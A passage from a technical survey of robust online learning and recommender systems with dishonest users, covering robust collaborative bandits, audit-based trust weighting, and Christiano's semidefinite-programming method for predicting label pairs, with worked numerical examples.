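The learner's average loss stays close to 1/2 because the learner can't distinguish good pairs from bad ones before they wear out. After wS/4 decisions, a user can have worn out at most a quarter of the actions, so action a still has its advantage of ε for most members. The regret per decision is then a constant fraction of ε. With n = wS/4, ε is of order √(S/n), and the total regret is of order √(TSN). Neither of Christiano's texts contains this argument, and a full proof would have to bound what the learner gains by dropping actions that start badly. If the argument holds, the conjectured rate is right for a group of half the users, fixed in advance, at every horizon beyond about S decisions per user. Like the theorem, the argument requires losses that react to the learner.

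### Few actions and many experts

With two actions, T = NS/2 is only N rounds, or one decision per user. The theorem then shows only that the learner can't avoid bad luck on a user's first decision, which is unsurprising. By the third decision, the user must repeat an action, and the construction has no untried actions left.

Adding experts doesn't bring the problem back. Suppose a million rules each recommend merchant A or merchant B. When a customer buys from A, the result tests every rule that recommended A, perhaps half a million of them. In the theorem, by contrast, each expert recommends a different action, so one purchase tests only one expert, and a user with 50 decisions can test at most 50 of the 100 experts.

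Extra experts increase regret even for a learner that knows which users to trust. *Periodic Bandits and Wireless Network Selection* cites a lower bound of order √(TS ln M / ln S) for M experts and S actions. But this added regret grows only with the logarithm of M, and the members of H share it, so the robust learner did well in the earlier example with two merchants and a million rules.

In 2016 Christiano didn't see how to extend his method to bandit feedback, even with two actions, without regret of order T^(2/3). The dissertation's correction for noisy estimates reduced this to √T.

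A large marketplace can still have a small S, because S depends only on the recommendations made within a single round. If every search returns at most five sellers of the product, S is at most 5, and the bound becomes informative after a few decisions per user. A service that may recommend any of 10,000 films at any time, using rules that favour different films, is much closer to the theorem's worst case.

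## What changes when honest users share the same average losses

In the construction behind Christiano's lower bound, a separate coin flip determines how well each action works for each user, so one user's experience gives no information about another's. Most work on groups of bandit learners with dishonest members instead assumes that every honest user has the same expected loss from a given action, although individual purchases may turn out well or badly. Some papers require this only within subgroups, so different subgroups can have different averages.

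When honest users share the same average losses, they can divide the search among themselves even if there are many actions. With 1,000 users, 100 actions and 50 decisions each, they can try every action 500 times. If single losses have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 500 honest reports has a standard error of about 0.018. In the worst-case construction with the same numbers, each member of the group lost about 25 out of a possible 50. With shared average losses, even a naive average limits the damage. Liars who send 5% of the reports on every action can hide a true difference of at most about 0.053, which adds at most about 2.6 to an honest user's loss over 50 decisions.

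The assumption also makes outliers detectable. Merchants A and B have true average losses of 0.30 and 0.35. If each of the 950 honest users has bought 100 times from each merchant, their personal averages for A cluster around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The 50 liars report 1 for A and 0 for B. If the learner takes the median of the 1,000 personal averages, the liars raise A's figure only from 0.300 to 0.303, which is about the 53rd percentile of the honest users' averages. They lower B's figure from 0.350 to 0.347, so A still looks better, whereas using the mean would put B ahead.

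When honest users share the same average losses, collecting more data limits the harm liars can do. After 10,000 purchases from each merchant, the honest averages lie ten times closer together than after 100, so liars can move the median only a tenth as far. A false report far outside the honest cluster has no more effect than one just beyond the median. Using the median works only if the learner can match each report to its sender and count each user once.

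### Learning whom to follow

Awerbuch and Kleinberg made early use of this assumption in *Competitive Collaborative Learning* (2005). In their model, a constant fraction of the users are honest, and the honest users form coalitions. A resource's expected quality at any given time is the same for all members of a coalition, but it may change over time. Dishonest users may do anything. Each user learns either which resource to choose or which other user to follow.

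The algorithm reduces the average regret per honest user to any chosen small constant in a time that grows only polylogarithmically (as a power of a logarithm). In the worst-case model, the time can grow in proportion to the number of actions.

A much simpler scheme shows how such speed is possible. Suppose ten of 1,000 sellers are good, and one purchase is enough to recognise a good one. A user searching alone needs about 91 purchases on average. If 1,000 honest users each try a random seller, about ten of them find a good one. In each later round, everyone still searching asks a random user for a tip and tries it. The number who know a good seller nearly doubles in each early round, and after about ten rounds almost everyone knows one. If 50 of the users are instead liars who always name a bad seller, this takes only about one round longer, because a user who gets a false tip makes one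 bad purchase and then asks someone else.

The scheme would fail if a good seller could turn bad, or if one purchase were weak evidence. A talk on Awerbuch and Kleinberg's work, also called *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, gives the example of an eBay seller who performs perfectly in some transactions but delays or withholds delivery in others. The seller may also have a "shill", an accomplice who boosts the seller's reputation.

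### Taking the median of many estimates

*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) describes more exactly how much harm liars do. In its model, an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its d known features. The weights are unknown but the same for all honest users, and each reward they receive includes independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. A share α of the N users, less than half, may send the server anything. Each user makes n decisions.

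The algorithm, RCLB (Robust Collaborative Phased Elimination for Linear Bandits), works in phases, and its target accuracy doubles from one phase to the next.

1. The server decides how often the users should try each remaining action, favouring those that reveal most about the weights.
2. It divides these trials equally among the users.
3. Each honest user estimates the weights from their own results and sends the estimate to the server. Liars send whatever they like.
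4. For each remaining action, the server computes the reward that each user's estimate predicts, and takes the median of these predictions.
5. The server drops every action whose median is too far below the highest one. The margin is proportional to 1 + α√N, so the server needs to know α or an upper bound on it.

The server needs only the predicted rewards to choose an action, and an ordinary median is enough to combine them. It never combines the users' weights into one robust estimate, because Mitra and colleagues explain that doing so could add a factor of √d to the regret.

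With high probability, each honest user's regret is

Õ((α + 1/√N)√(dn)).

A user learning alone has regret of order √(dn). With 1,000 users and 5% liars, the factor in brackets is about 0.082, so the bound is roughly a twelfth of the bound for learning alone. Adding users shrinks the 1/√N term but not α. With 5% liars, the two terms are equal at 400 users, and adding more users beyond that lowers the bound only a little.

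The proof assumes at least Nd decisions per user, because each user must try every action in the server's plan at least once per phase. With 1,000 users and five features, that is 5,000 decisions per user. An ordinary bandit with 100 unrelated actions needs 100 features, which raises the requirement to 100,000. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier case with 100 actions and 50 decisions per user, although the shared averages help there too.

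### How much the liars can conceal

The α term has a matching lower bound, at least for two actions. The bound assumes that each user is independently a liar with probability α and that the learner gives every user the same action in each round. Mitra and colleagues prove that any such learner has regret of at least order α√n per honest user in some problem, however many users there are.

The proof constructs two worlds in which different actions are best but the server receives the same data. Suppose α is 0.04, n is 100, and an action's average reward differs by 0.0104 between the worlds. The distributions of an honest user's 100 results in the two worlds are then nearly the same, overlapping by about 96%. The liars choose their reports to offset the remaining difference, so no calculation on the combined reports can distinguish the worlds. In at least one world, the learner picks the wrong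 action at least half the time, so each honest user loses at least 0.52 on average, slightly more than α√n, which is 0.4.

The median is essentially the best possible defence in this example. Liars who make up 4% of users can shift the median of the personal averages by at most 0.0052, half the gap they can conceal from any learner.

The upper and lower bounds still don't fully match. The upper bound multiplies α√n by √d, and a construction with only two actions can't show whether this factor is necessary. The lower bound also excludes learners that give different users different actions. All the algorithms in the paper's main results roughly satisfy this restriction, since they give every honest user the same trials.

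### Why α√n is smaller than √(αn)

In the worst-case model with all losses visible, liars add about √(αn) to the bound for each honest user. When honest users share the same average losses, this term falls to α√n, a reduction by a factor of 1/√α. With α = 0.04, the two terms are 2 and 0.4 after 100 decisions, and 20 and 4 after 10,000. The advantage is greatest when liars are rare, and at α = 0.01 it is a factor of ten.

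The figure of 0.4 covers only the damage from liars and leaves out the 1/√N term, the dimension and the constants. With 100 decisions per user, the theorem applies to at most 50 users, even when d is 2. The figures for 10,000 decisions give a fairer comparison because the theorem then covers 1,000 users when d is 2.

The difference comes from how much damage each liar can do. In the shared-average model, all honest users together lose about √n per liar, or 10 over 100 decisions, which is roughly what one person would lose by learning alone. In the worst-case model, a liar can make a good expert look worse by about √(n/α) = 50 before the expert's filter stops the expert from advising that liar. The filter has to allow this much because an honest user's losses may follow any pattern, so a long run of bad results could be genuine. When honest users have the same average losses, the learner can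 compare each user with the others, and independent noise makes long runs of bad luck rare.

The saving therefore comes from the statistical assumptions rather than a better defence against the same attack. Part of the gap could also come from a loose bound, since √(αn) may not be necessary in the worst-case model.

### Contexts and simulations

In a contextual version, the features of every action may change from round to round. The server again takes the median of the users' predictions for each action and attaches a margin of error that grows with α. If the margin for some action is too wide, the server tries that action. Otherwise it discards the clearly worse actions and checks the rest against a stricter limit, until all the remaining margins are tiny and it chooses the action with the best optimistic estimate. Regret is again Õ((α + 1/√N)√(dn)) per honest user.

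All users see the same features in a given round, and the server gives them all the same action. This setup suits a group of robots exploring one environment better than a marketplace where one customer wants a lamp and another wants a bicycle.

Mitra and colleagues also cover outcomes that depend on the weighted sum through a known curve, as in logistic regression for yes/no results. The bound becomes roughly (α + √(d/N))√(dn), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the curve. The share of liars must be below about 28% instead of 50%.

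The experiments used artificial data with 50 actions and five features. Attackers subtracted 5 from high rewards and added 5 to low ones, although no true average exceeded 1. When 10% of users were attackers, a version of RCLB that used means instead of medians had linear regret. RCLB's regret was sublinear and close to that of the mean-based version with no attackers. The contextual method also did better than users learning alone.

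Constant factors still matter with 100 users. For the contextual simulation, the paper plots theoretical curves of 17(α + 1/√N)√(dn) for the robust method and 3√(dn) for a user learning alone. With 10% attackers, the robust method's curve is 3.4√(dn), slightly higher than the curve for a user alone, even though the simulation found that the robust method improved on learning alone.

### Testing other people's recommendations

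A user can also ignore the losses others report and try the actions they recommend. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) studies honest users, who recommend the action they currently think is best, and malicious users, who can recommend anything. Each of the K actions has a fixed average reward that is the same for every honest user.

The honest users first divide the actions among themselves, and each keeps testing a small permanent share. Each user can also hold two recommended actions. At the end of each phase, the user asks a random contact for a recommendation and replaces the worse of the two with it. Once the best action has spread to everyone, each honest user explores only a few other actions.

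A single malicious user can destroy this advantage by repeatedly recommending bad actions. The 2020 algorithm therefore blocks a contact for a while if the recommended action doesn't become the user's most-played action in the next phase. The blocks grow longer over time, so each malicious user can keep only a constant number of bad actions in circulation. With h honest and m malicious users, all in contact with one another, regret per honest user is of order

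(K/h + m) ln n / Δ,

plus a term that doesn't grow with n. Here Δ is the gap between the two best actions. The corresponding figure for learning alone is K ln n / Δ.

With 200 merchants, 950 honest users and 50 liars, the factor in front of ln n / Δ falls from 200 to about 50. But if the number of users grows tenfold and the share of liars stays at 5%, the number of liars m is 500, and the bound is worse than for a user who learns alone. This method gets worse with the number of liars a user can hear from, whereas the median is affected by their share.

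Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, therefore limit who can contact whom. They find that the 2020 blocking rule can then fail badly, because honest users block each other. Suppose the honest users are connected in a line, each in contact with their neighbours and one malicious user. The malicious user attacks the users at the far end, who know only bad actions.

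1. The malicious user recommends a mediocre action to one of them.
2. An honest neighbour then recommends a bad action, the best that the neighbour knows.
3. The mediocre action beats it, so the user blocks the neighbour, through whom the best action would later have arrived.

In the construction, the first such block starts soon after phase 256 and lasts until phase 66,564, which ends after about 4.4 billion rounds. The malicious user then repeats the attack further along the line, and the next block lasts until about round 2 × 10^19. The regret of the last user in the line can be nearly linear until a time doubly exponential in the number of users.

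Vial and colleagues correct this by making users slower to block each other. A user blocks a contact only if the action that contact recommended gets very few plays and the user's own favourite hasn't changed for some time. A user who has just discovered a better action therefore doesn't yet block others for recommending worse ones. As long as the honest users form a connected network, the m in the bound becomes the number of malicious users in direct contact with the user. With one such contact, the factor of 50 in the example falls to little more than 1.

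In simulations on random networks, the older rule could do worse than no blocking when half of all possible links existed, and worse than learning alone when only a quarter existed. The new rule did better than no blocking at every density tested.

The method also needs no honest majority, because users judge every recommendation by their own results. But this relies on honest users having the same average losses. If a seller's goods suit the person who recommends them but not the person who tries them, users following the rule treat an honest recommendation like a malicious one.

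### What audits add when most feedback is false

A learner may not observe the true rewards of its own actions. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, ten evaluators score the learner's actions, and the learner observes the true reward only in occasional audits. The paper claims that without audits, regret must grow linearly if honest evaluators are a minority in some contexts.

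The claim is correct, but the printed proof needs a repair. It compares two worlds with opposite best actions and has the liars report the same figures in both. Those figures are true in the second world, so all evaluators agree there but disagree in the first, and a learner could tell the worlds apart. Adding a group of liars as large as the honest group fixes this. Suppose two evaluators favour action A, two favour B, and the other six give every action the same score. Either pair could be the honest one, and the reports are identical in both cases, so the learner must do badly in at least one.

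Christiano's guarantee avoids this problem even when most users lie, because it measures how well each honest user does by that user's own reports. In this setting, all evaluators score actions against one common truth, and nobody knows whose scores match it.

CESA-LinUCB learns how far to trust each evaluator in each context by checking, in every audited round, which scores agree with the audit. In every round, audited or not, it fits its reward estimates to the scores, weighted by trust. Trusting a liar biases the estimates permanently, while distrusting an honest evaluator only wastes data. If the learner keeps a fifth of the useful data, regret grows by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

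If the learner audits a share p of T rounds, its regret is at most of order

√(T d_VC / p) + d√T + ε_tol T,

up to logarithmic factors. The number d_VC measures how complicated the boundary between an evaluator's honest and dishonest contexts can be, and ε_tol is the bias that the learner tolerates in an evaluator it trusts. Auditing 5% of rounds instead of all of them multiplies the first term by about 4.5. This dependence on p is natural. In T rounds there are pT audits, which can't reliably reveal a difference much smaller than 1/√(pT), and missing a difference of that size in every round costs √(T/p).

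The simulations use 20 features and five actions. With linear boundaries, 5,000 rounds and a 5% audit rate, the simulated regret is about 100. The first two terms of the bound are far higher for the same settings, adding up to about 2,900 when constants and logarithms are ignored. At audit rates below about 1%, the algorithm failed to learn which users to trust.

Ordinary LinUCB and its median version had linear regret, but neither uses the audits, so beating them doesn't show how much the trust weights contribute. A more informative baseline would be a learner that ignores the evaluators and uses only the audits. The paper describes this baseline but reports no result for it. It might do fairly well, since a 5% audit rate would give it 250 audits over 5,000 rounds, or about 50 per action to estimate that action's 20 weights.

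The guarantee also assumes that nobody can corrupt the audits and that each audit is more likely than not to identify a trustworthy evaluator correctly. A marketplace's test purchases might meet both conditions, unless sellers can recognise the staff who make them.

### Differing tastes and changing sellers

People have different tastes, so honest users may not share the same average losses. Suppose their average losses with a merchant vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.1. More purchases then can't reduce the spread of their observed averages below 0.1. With 5% liars, the median for each merchant can stay wrong by about 0.0066, and liars can permanently hide a gap of about 0.013 between two merchants. Over 10,000 decisions, this could add about 130 to each honest user's total loss. If honest users did share the same averages, and single purchases had a standard deviation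 of 0.4, the added loss would be about 5.

Groups with shared tastes are a partial answer. Awerbuch and Kleinberg's coalitions allow for them, and Pal and colleagues' result on hidden clusters shows that a learner can discover such groups when everyone is honest. But liars can concentrate on imitating one group. If the 950 honest users are split evenly among four tastes, each group has about 240 members, and fifty liars who imitate one group make up about 17% of its apparent members, compared with 5% of all users. With 20 tastes, each group has fewer than 50 honest members, so the liars outnumber the honest members of any group they join and control its median. Mitra and colleagues leave open the case where users' average losses are similar but not identical.

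Only some of these methods can handle sellers who change over time. RCLB never retries an action it has dropped, so it would miss a bad seller who improves. Its contextual version can follow changes that show up in the features, such as a new price or delivery time, as long as the weights stay the same. Awerbuch and Kleinberg allow quality itself to change if all members of a coalition would experience the same change at the same time.

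A dishonest eBay seller can violate even the assumption that honest users have the same average losses. The assumption holds if the seller cheats one buyer in ten at random, because every buyer then has the same expected loss. It fails if the seller delivers promptly to well-known reviewers and cheats newcomers, and the reviewers' honest praise then misleads everyone else. Christiano makes this objection to Awerbuch and Kleinberg's model, calling the shared average a strong assumption that adversarial resources, such as dishonest sellers, are likely to violate.

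## Predicting pairs of labels with a semidefinite program

If honest users can have different average losses with the same seller, a learner has to find out which users suit which sellers. The filters described so far can't do this because they judge users one at a time. Christiano's method for collaborative filtering instead uses an algorithm that makes predictions about pairs. *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming* (Christiano, 2014) presents an early version of this algorithm for a more general problem, online local learning.

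In this problem there are N objects, and each can have one of L labels. A round has three steps.

1. The learner sees two of the objects.
2. It gives a probability to every possible pair of labels for them.
3. It sees the loss of every pair of labels, a number between −1 and 1, and incurs the average of these losses under its probabilities.

The benchmark is the best fixed labelling in hindsight, which gives each object one label for all T rounds. The objects could be users and sellers, labelled by their tastes and qualities. They could also be sports teams labelled by rank, and the learner would predict who wins each match. In the simplest case, online max-cut, there are only two labels and the learner predicts whether two objects have the same one.

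### Too many labellings

Running multiplicative weights with all L^N labellings as experts would give regret of order √(TN log L), but it is as impractical as keeping a copy of each expert for every group of users. The shortcut that simulated those copies doesn't work here because each loss depends on two objects, so the weight of a labelling no longer splits into one factor per object. Even after the last round, finding the best labelling is NP-hard, meaning no known efficient algorithm always finds it.

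However, the learner only needs probabilities for the labels of the two objects it is given, not a labelling. Christiano describes predicting these probabilities directly as "cutting out the middle man". They can all be stored in a matrix with a row and a column for each combination of an object and a label, where each entry is the probability that both combinations are true. For 1,000 objects and two labels, the matrix has four million entries.

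Any matrix that comes from real random labels satisfies three simple rules: no entry is negative, the probabilities for each pair of objects add up to 1, and an object has the same chance of a given label in every pair. These rules are easy to check, but they only ensure that each pair makes sense by itself. Christiano notes that a learner competing with every matrix that satisfies them has regret of at least order √(TN²).

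A coin-tossing example shows why. Suppose the learner meets each of the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 objects once. For each pair, a coin toss determines whether "same label" has a loss of 1 and "different labels" a loss of −1, or the reverse. Every learner has an expected total loss of 0. But the rules allow a matrix with any combination of "same" and "different" across the pairs, so the best matrix in hindsight matches every toss and has a total loss of −499,500. The regret is therefore 1 per round. The learner gains nothing from the links between pairs and would have to see each pair many times before it could do well.

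### The eigenvalue test

The missing requirement is that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Every matrix from real random labels meets this requirement. Suppose we give each combination of an object and a label any number as its weight, then add up the weights of the combinations that turn out to be true. The average square of this sum can't be negative, and it depends only on the weights and the probabilities in the matrix. If the matrix had a negative eigenvalue, some choice of weights would make this average negative.

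An example with three objects and two equally likely labels is enough to illustrate the test. In this case, a smaller matrix contains the same information as the full one. It has 1s on the diagonal, and its entry for two different objects is the probability that their labels agree minus the probability that they differ. The full matrix passes the test exactly when the smaller one does.

Suppose first that two of the objects, chosen at random, share a label and the third has the other label. Each pair then differs with probability 2/3, so the entry for each pair is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3:

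| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Object 2 | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Object 3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 1/3, 4/3 and 4/3, so the matrix passes. Now suppose the entry for every pair is −1, which means that the two objects in each pair always have different labels. Any one pair can differ, but three objects can't all differ when there are only two labels. The eigenvalues are now −1, 2 and 2, so the matrix fails.

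The test accepts some matrices that no probability distribution over real labellings could produce. For example, if every pair among three objects differs with probability 3/4, the eigenvalues are 0, 3/2 and 3/2, and the matrix passes. But a real labelling of three objects has at most two differing pairs, so the average probability can't exceed 2/3. Accepting these extra matrices doesn't hurt the learner, because the set still contains every real labelling, and a learner that does nearly as well as the best matrix also does nearly as well as the best labelling. If the correct answer for every pair were always "different", the learner could even beat the best labelling, with 75% of its predictions correct against 67%.

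For large numbers of objects, the test rules out a great deal. With 1,000 objects, the simple rules still allow every pair to differ with probability 1. The eigenvalue test allows an equal probability of at most 0.5005 for every pair, which is also what a real labelling achieves by dividing the objects into two halves. In the coin-tossing example, the best matrix that passes the test has a total loss of no less than about −31,600, compared with −499,500 before. (The total can't go below −N/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of coin results, which is about 2√N.)

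This approach is a semidefinite relaxation. It replaces the labellings, which are too numerous to search, with a larger but simpler set that a program can optimise over efficiently.

### Mirror descent and the penalty on commitment

The learner still needs a way to choose a matrix in each round. It could take the one with the lowest loss so far, but when two matrices are nearly tied, this choice can jump back and forth and be wrong every time. Mirror descent prevents such jumps by adding a penalty R(X), called a regulariser, which is lowest for matrices that commit to little:

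X = the matrix that minimises (total past loss of X) + R(X)/η.

Here η is again the step size. Multiplicative weights is a special case, in which X is a list of probabilities for the experts and R is their negative entropy. (Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.)

The regret is lower when the regulariser R has a small range and strong curvature. If R's highest and lowest values differ by D, starting without favouring any choice adds at most D/η to the regret. Reacting to each round also adds regret, but less if R curves strongly, because one loss then moves the minimum less. For M experts, entropy has a range of ln M, which gives the (ln M)/η term in the bound for multiplicative weights.

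Entropy would work for labellings too, with a range of N ln L, but the learner has only a matrix of pairwise probabilities, which may not come from any distribution over labellings. Christiano instead uses the entropy of a Gaussian. For every positive semidefinite matrix, there are real-valued random variables whose average products equal the matrix's entries. Of all the distributions with these average products, a Gaussian has the greatest entropy, which is half the logarithm of the matrix's determinant plus a constant. A sample from this Gaussian is not a labelling, since some of its values are negative, but the Gaussian's entropy still measures how much uncertainty the matrix leaves about the labels.

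The regulariser is therefore

R(X) = −log det(LX + I) = −Σ ln(1 + Lλ),

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the eigenvalues λ of X. Adding I is necessary because many valid matrices have an eigenvalue of 0, and the logarithm of their determinant would be minus infinity.

In the example with three objects, log det(2X + I) is 3.47 if the labels are independent coin tosses, 3.37 for the matrix in the table, and 1.95 for any fixed labelling. The penalty R is −log det(2X + I), so it rises as the matrix represents more certainty about the labels.

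### From the range to the regret bound

The range of R follows from a short calculation. The matrix has LN eigenvalues. None is negative, and they add up to N, because each object's label probabilities add up to 1 along the diagonal. Since ln(1 + Lλ) flattens out as λ grows, the sum is greatest when all eigenvalues equal 1/L. Each then contributes ln 2, so the total lies between 0 and LN ln 2. (The dissertation prints 1 for the diagonal entries, which should be the label probabilities, and calls the logarithm convex instead of concave.)

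With this range, Christiano obtains

Regret ≤ ηT + (LN ln 2)/η,

which is 2√(LNT ln 2) at the best step size. If the learner has a forecast of each round's losses, the term ηT shrinks to η times the sum of the squared forecast errors. With 1,000 objects, two labels and a million rounds, the bound without forecasts is about 74,000, or 0.074 per round. The corresponding figure for a learner that competes with all the locally consistent matrices, √(TN²), is 1 per round.

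The bound also depends on the curvature of R, which is harder to establish. The 2014 paper used the Gaussians again:

1. Take two matrices that would have different losses in the current round. Their Gaussians must then be noticeably different distributions.
2. Toss a coin to decide which Gaussian to sample from. The toss adds uncertainty, so the mixture has more entropy than the two Gaussians have on average.
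3. The average of the two matrices has its own Gaussian, and this has at least as much entropy as the mixture.

The log determinant is therefore curved, in the sense that its value at the midpoint is higher than the average of its values at the two ends. But the first step compares single entries of the matrices, which loses a factor of L² when there are many labels. The resulting regret was of order √(NL³T).

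Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues (2015), in *Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning*, tightened the regret bound without changing the algorithm. They calculated exactly how far a small change in the losses can move the minimum. The factors of L in their formula cancel, leaving at most 4 for any number of labels. This gives regret of order √(NLT), the rate Christiano uses in the dissertation.

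### What the log determinant saves

In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Online Matrix Prediction*, Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz (2012) gave an earlier algorithm that also uses positive semidefinite matrices. It predicts one entry of a hidden matrix in each round, and it applies if the matrix can be written as the difference of two positive semidefinite matrices with small diagonal entries. For online max-cut, its regret is at most 2√(TN log N). They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below √(TN/16), so their bound could be improved by at most a factor of order √(log N).

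The logarithm comes from their regulariser, the von Neumann entropy, which applies the ordinary entropy formula to a matrix's eigenvalues. A fixed cut has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to N, while an uncommitted matrix has N eigenvalues of 1. The von Neumann entropies of these two N × N matrices differ by N ln N, or about 6,900 for 1,000 objects. Their log determinants differ by less than N ln 2, or about 690.

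With the log determinant, it takes about 550 rounds per object to bring regret down to 0.1 per round on the scale from −1 to 1, regardless of the number of objects. The 2012 bound requires about 3,000 rounds per object for 1,000 objects and 8,600 for a billion. Christiano argues that this matters for recommenders because new users would otherwise wait longer for good recommendations as the service grew.

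Moridomi, Hatano and Takimoto (2017), in *Online linear optimization with the log-determinant regularizer*, found that the log determinant does well as a regulariser when the losses are sparse, as they are here because each round concerns a single pair of objects. For a broader class of losses, their bound for it was slightly worse than the bound for a much simpler regulariser, the sum of the squared entries.

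Moridomi and colleagues also extended the method to problems that Christiano's analysis doesn't cover. One is the usual form of collaborative filtering, in which the learner predicts ratings and competes with matrices whose trace norm (the sum of their singular values) is limited. For n users and n films, with a trace norm limit proportional to n, Hazan and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret of order √(n^1.5 T log n) and a lower bound without the logarithm. Moridomi and colleagues report the optimal rate, which removes the logarithm from the upper bound. These results concern the total loss of all users, so they don't protect the honest ones.

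### Why many labels are expensive

The efficient algorithm's regret grows with √L, while that of the impractical algorithm that tracks every labelling grows only with √(log L). The table compares the bounds per round for 1,000 objects and a million rounds, with constants set to 1. Regret can't exceed 2 per round, so a bound above 2 guarantees nothing.

| Labels L | 2014 analysis, √(NL³T) | 2015 analysis, √(NLT) | Every labelling, √(NT ln L) |
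|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.068 |

In 2014 Christiano correctly believed that a better analysis would give √(NLT). He also thought another regulariser on the same matrices would quite likely reach √(NT log L), but Awasthi and colleagues give evidence against this, based on the planted clique problem.

A clique is a group of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. If each pair of n vertices is joined with probability 1/2, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n vertices. Choosing k vertices at random and joining them all to one another plants a clique of size k. Computer scientists widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether a graph contains a planted clique if k is well below √n, for example n^0.4.

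Awasthi and colleagues show that a much better learner could do this:

1. Divide the vertices at random into k/10 groups of equal size.
2. Treat each group as an object and the vertices in it as its possible labels. A labelling then picks one vertex from each group.
3. Ask the learner about every pair of groups once. It scores 1 if the two vertices it picks are joined and 0 otherwise.

Without a planted clique, any learner scores about half the maximum, because it can't know whether two vertices are joined before it picks them. With a planted clique, each group contains about ten clique vertices on average, and the labelling that picks a clique vertex wherever possible scores almost the maximum. For k = 1,000 there are 100 groups and 4,950 pairs, so the two scores are about 2,475 and nearly 4,950. A learner with regret far below 2,475 would score well above half the maximum only when there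 is a clique, so its score would reveal whether there is one.

For k close to √n, the number of groups N and the number of labels L both grow roughly like √n, and T is about N²/2. The existing bound √(NLT) is then at least as large as T, so it doesn't help to find the clique. But if the exponent of L were below 1 by any fixed amount, as in √(NL^0.9 T), regret would become small compared with T on large graphs. An efficient learner with such a bound would solve a problem that experts believe is intractable.

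This evidence depends on an unproven conjecture about random graphs. Planted clique also has algorithms that take only slightly more than polynomial time. Awasthi and colleagues therefore give a second version of the argument, in which the hidden group is merely more densely connected than the rest and the best known algorithms are much slower. They leave open whether a learner could lower its regret by running longer, though still for less than exponential time.

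The barrier also applies only to learners that can handle any losses. Hazan and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for predicting matches between N teams with regret of order √(TN log³ N), which is possible because the losses depend only on which team ranks higher. This problem requires N labels, one for each rank, so the general bound √(NLT) would be N√T, no better than treating each pair of teams separately. If the number of labels is small and fixed, as in Christiano's use of the method for collaborative filtering, √L and √(log L) differ only by a constant factor.

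Losses that depend on three objects at once are harder to handle. A learner can treat every pair of objects as a single object, but there are about N²/2 pairs, so regret rises to order N√T even with two labels. Christiano expected improving on this approach to be extremely difficult.

### Running time

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but in every round it has to solve an optimisation problem over a matrix with LN rows. Christiano doesn't give a more exact running time. Hazan and colleagues say their related method takes about N³ steps per round, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that a competing algorithm for collaborative filtering needs at least N⁴.

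With 1,000 objects, N³ is a billion steps per round. A computer that performs ten billion steps per second would finish a million rounds in about 28 hours. With a million objects, a single round would take more than three years, and a matrix for two labels would have four trillion entries. Updating the matrix only once every 100 rounds would cut the computation by a factor of 100 but make the regret bound ten times as large.

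Work since 2014 has improved regret but not speed. Awasthi and colleagues analyse the same algorithm, and Moridomi and colleagues list only regret bounds as their contributions.

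## Collaborative filtering with untrusted users

The semidefinite algorithm predicts labels for pairs of objects, such as a customer and a seller in a marketplace. But it keeps only the total loss over all rounds low, so liars can still gain at the expense of honest users. Christiano solves this by changing what the labels mean.

### Accepting or declining an interaction

As in the go/no-go model from the first section, the learner accepts or declines each interaction between a user and a resource. An adversary sets the loss ℓ, which lies between −1 and 1. The learner sees ℓ only if it accepts, and its loss is 0 if it declines.

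For a group of users H, the benchmark is

OPT(H) = the minimum, over sets S of resources, of Σ ℓ_t

where the sum runs over the rounds in which a member of H meets a resource in S. It includes interactions that the learner declined. The best set therefore contains every resource whose losses for H add up to less than zero. If the members of H would have had total losses of −40, −5 and 12 with three sellers, OPT(H) is −45.

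A loss of 0 must mean the user would be just as happy doing something else. Christiano (2014) points out in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* that watching a good film counts as a loss for someone who would otherwise have watched a great one. Because the model doesn't rank resources, it is less useful to a shopper choosing among hundreds of sellers of the same item.

The other party can also be a user, as when a driver meets a passenger. In the simplest version, both incur the same loss, and the benchmark is what the members of H would have lost by interacting only with one another. To cover both versions, Christiano puts users and resources into a single set of objects, so that a group can contain honest users and the best resources for them. In this section, N is the total number of objects, so a market with 1,000 users and 200 sellers has N = 1,200.

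### How paid reviews mislead the obvious algorithm

An obvious approach is to label every object 1 or 0, accept an interaction when both labels are 1, and use the semidefinite algorithm to compete with the best labelling. This does not protect honest users from false reports, because it minimises the total reported loss of all users.

Suppose seller E overcharges slightly and pays 50 of the 1,000 users to report a loss of −1 after every purchase. Seller F is good, and everyone reports truthfully about F.

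| | Seller E | Seller F |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users' loss per purchase | 0.04 | −0.3 |
| Liars' reported loss per purchase | −1 | −0.3 |
| Total if every user buys once | −12 | −300 |

Accepting every interaction gives a reported total of −312, which no other labelling beats. Accepting only F gives −300, and excluding the liars as well gives −285. A learner that does as well as the best labelling therefore sends honest users to E, where they lose a total of 38 each time they all buy. The liars benefit from reporting truthfully about F, because it makes them look like customers worth serving.

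The liars can do more damage by reporting more often. If each liar reports ten purchases from E for every purchase an honest user makes, E can inflict a loss of 0.25 on each honest customer. Accepting everything then gives −562.5, which is still the lowest total, even though the honest users lose most of what they gain from F.

More labels could describe a policy in which honest users buy only from F while the liars buy from both sellers. That would fix this example, but liars could still create false gains by adapting their reports to the learner's choices. In 2014, Christiano wrote that he had tried richer sets of policies and could not get a guarantee for every group that way.

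### Labels as changes to the current policy

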